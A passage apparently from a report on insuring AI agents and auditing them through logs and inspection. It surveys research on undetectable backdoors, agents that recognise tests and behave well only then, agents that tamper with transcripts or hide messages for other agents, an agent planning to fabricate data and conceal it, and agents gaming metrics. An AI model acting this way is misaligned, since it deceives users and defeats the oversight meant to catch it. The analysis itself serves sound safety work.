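The result is narrower for an auditor who can also read the model's weights and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, in two simple types of model, a trainer can hide a backdoor from such an auditor by following the agreed procedure on the agreed data but tampering with the random numbers it starts from. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that these proofs cover only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, which excludes ordinary pre-trained models. An extension to language models relies on a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical.

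Later work has moved closer to the networks people use. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers deep networks with whole-number inputs, a fixed random first layer, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The honest and backdoored models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would hardly help an auditor tell them apart. The backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical. Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them in one of the 2022 backdoors for fully visible models, where someone without the key could do better than the trainer who held it.

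In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in two widely used types of image classifier. None of the five established defences they tried removed the backdoor without making the model unusable. They conjecture that auditors can't detect these backdoors in practice, but haven't proved it.

An auditor who has tested a model and found nothing therefore can't rule out a backdoor, though none of this is evidence that today's commercial agents contain them. A recorder outside the model would still log the email to the newspaper, and a deposit could still pay for the harm it caused. But an insurer that relies on past behaviour might set the premium far too low.

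An outsider may be able to prevent a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer could prove that it followed the agreed procedure, using random numbers from the client. Producing that proof takes much more work than the training, and the approach is less suitable when the client is also paying the trainer to design the procedure. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a backdoor can sometimes be weakened or removed without detecting it or seeing the weights. But according to *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), defence is impossible with realistic computing power if the models are flexible enough for programs to be hidden inside them.

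### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real work can behave differently in the test, even without a planted backdoor. Apollo Research and OpenAI reportedly found in 2025 that the rate at which a model recognised tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run, but these figures need confirmation. A count based on what a model writes would also miss cases where it recognises a test without mentioning it.

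The break-in at Hugging Face, in which agents searched for details of the scorer, is more recent evidence that agents can act on knowledge of how they are being tested. Hua and colleagues note that the outside investigators also found that agents had looked for ways to tamper with their own transcripts. Those agents knew they were being tested, so the incident doesn't show how often agents can recognise a disguised test.

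An agent that recognises only some tests could still seriously mislead an insurer. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5% of real sessions, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It would fail only 0.5% of the tests, and an insurer that relied on them would charge about a tenth of the right premium. Records of real work would correct this error, because they would show breaches at the full 5% rate. They would be less useful against an agent that misbehaves only when the stakes are high, since the log might contain no earlier high-stakes case.

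### Harm outside the trace and across many agents

A trace covers only what the harness records. If the assistant emails the client's file to Alice, and her account automatically forwards it to the newspaper, the trace contains only a permitted email. The assistant could also hide a message for another agent in the wording of a routine reply. The log would contain the full reply, but a reader might not notice the message. A second party's records can help reveal the forwarding, as they can with other gaps in a log, but they don't help reveal the hidden message.

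Agents can also cause harm when they all follow their rules. Suppose the purchasing agents at 200 clinics are each allowed to order an extra month's supply of a drug when the wholesaler's stock runs low. One clinic places a large but ordinary order, and the stock runs low. The other agents then order the extra supply, and by evening the wholesaler has nothing left for a hospital that needs the drug. None of the 200 logs contains a violation, so no provider forfeits its deposit.

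Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that some failures between agents are beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. They distinguish three settings by how much governance the agents share. If one health service ran all 200 purchasing agents, it could combine their logs and limit the total order. If the clinics were independent but bought through one marketplace, they could agree on a rationing rule, though each would be tempted to seek an exception. If the agents bought from anyone on the open internet, nobody could set the limit.

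"Total orders never exceed 10,000 boxes" is a safety property of the combined log, so a program with that log could check it as easily as it could check a list of email recipients. But nobody has the combined log or has promised to obey the rule. A bond would also need a way to divide the loss among 200 providers, none of which caused the shortage alone. The marketplace could collect a small contribution from each clinic in advance, but the careful clinics would then help pay for the others.

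### The same trace with different motives

A trace shows what an agent did, but often not why. An assistant that emailed a newspaper might have confused two addresses, followed a hidden instruction in a web page, or pursued a goal of its own. The final tool call could be identical in all three cases.

Earlier log entries may suggest why the assistant sent the email. If it had just read a page telling it to contact the newspaper, prompt injection is the most obvious possible cause. But to find out whether the page caused the email, an investigator would have to replay the session many times with and without the instruction, because the original log covers only one run.

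An agent's written reasoning can also reveal a motive. Hua and colleagues report that during training, OpenAI saw an agent propose in a task summary to invent missing historical data and hide this from the user. That is strong evidence of planned deception, but the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence of honesty. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI and the outside investigators studied records from the same agents and still gave different accounts of the motive.

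The log may also omit what the user wanted. Catalini and colleagues warn that agents can meet every measurable target without fulfilling the intention behind the work. For example, if a firm told an agent to reduce the number of open complaints, the agent might close them all without solving any. It would meet the target, and every log entry would be accurate.

Compensation often doesn't depend on motive. If an agent emails a firm's file to a stranger, verifiable agent insurance pays the firm whether the agent did it by mistake or on purpose, so nobody has to interpret the model. Motive matters more when somebody has to decide whether to keep running the agent. An agent that got the address wrong may need only a small fix, but one that leaked the file to pursue its own goal may do something quite different next time.

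### Should anyone inspect the model as well?

Inspecting a model's internals may reveal how it would behave in situations that haven't occurred yet. A log can't show how an assistant would respond to a trigger it has never encountered, but the assistant's weights largely determine that response. Schneider's limit on monitors doesn't apply to methods that analyse the program itself, though he left open how much more those methods could enforce.

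Recent work on backdoors gives this argument some support. Eggen and colleagues write that someone who inspects the weights can easily find the signature-based backdoor from 2022, which no practical amount of querying can reveal. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more general result about attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels on poisoned training data. If the model can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training. An attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this prediction.

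But Kaneko's defender needs labelled examples of the trigger as well as access to the model, and inspecting the weights doesn't by itself supply those examples. They might come from deliberate attacks on the model or from earlier incidents that may already have harmed someone. The proof also excludes attackers who alter the weights or the random numbers directly, as in the backdoors that survive full inspection. Barez and colleagues found in their 2026 survey that explanations of ordinary model behaviour are often incomplete too.

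Inspection therefore has the same weakness as a log. If an inspector finds a hidden trigger, that is a good reason to stop using the model, but the model may still have one even if the inspector finds nothing. The public would also have to trust the inspector, who would probably need the developer's permission to see the weights.

Registers, logs and deposits should not wait until inspection improves, because they can already help the law firm identify the provider, prove the leak and recover some money without an explanation of the model. Inspection is most valuable where compensation would fail, such as for an agent that could cause a catastrophe. But a clean inspection is too weak a reason to give such an agent dangerous access today. Withholding access is safer because it works even if nobody can predict what the agent would have done with it.
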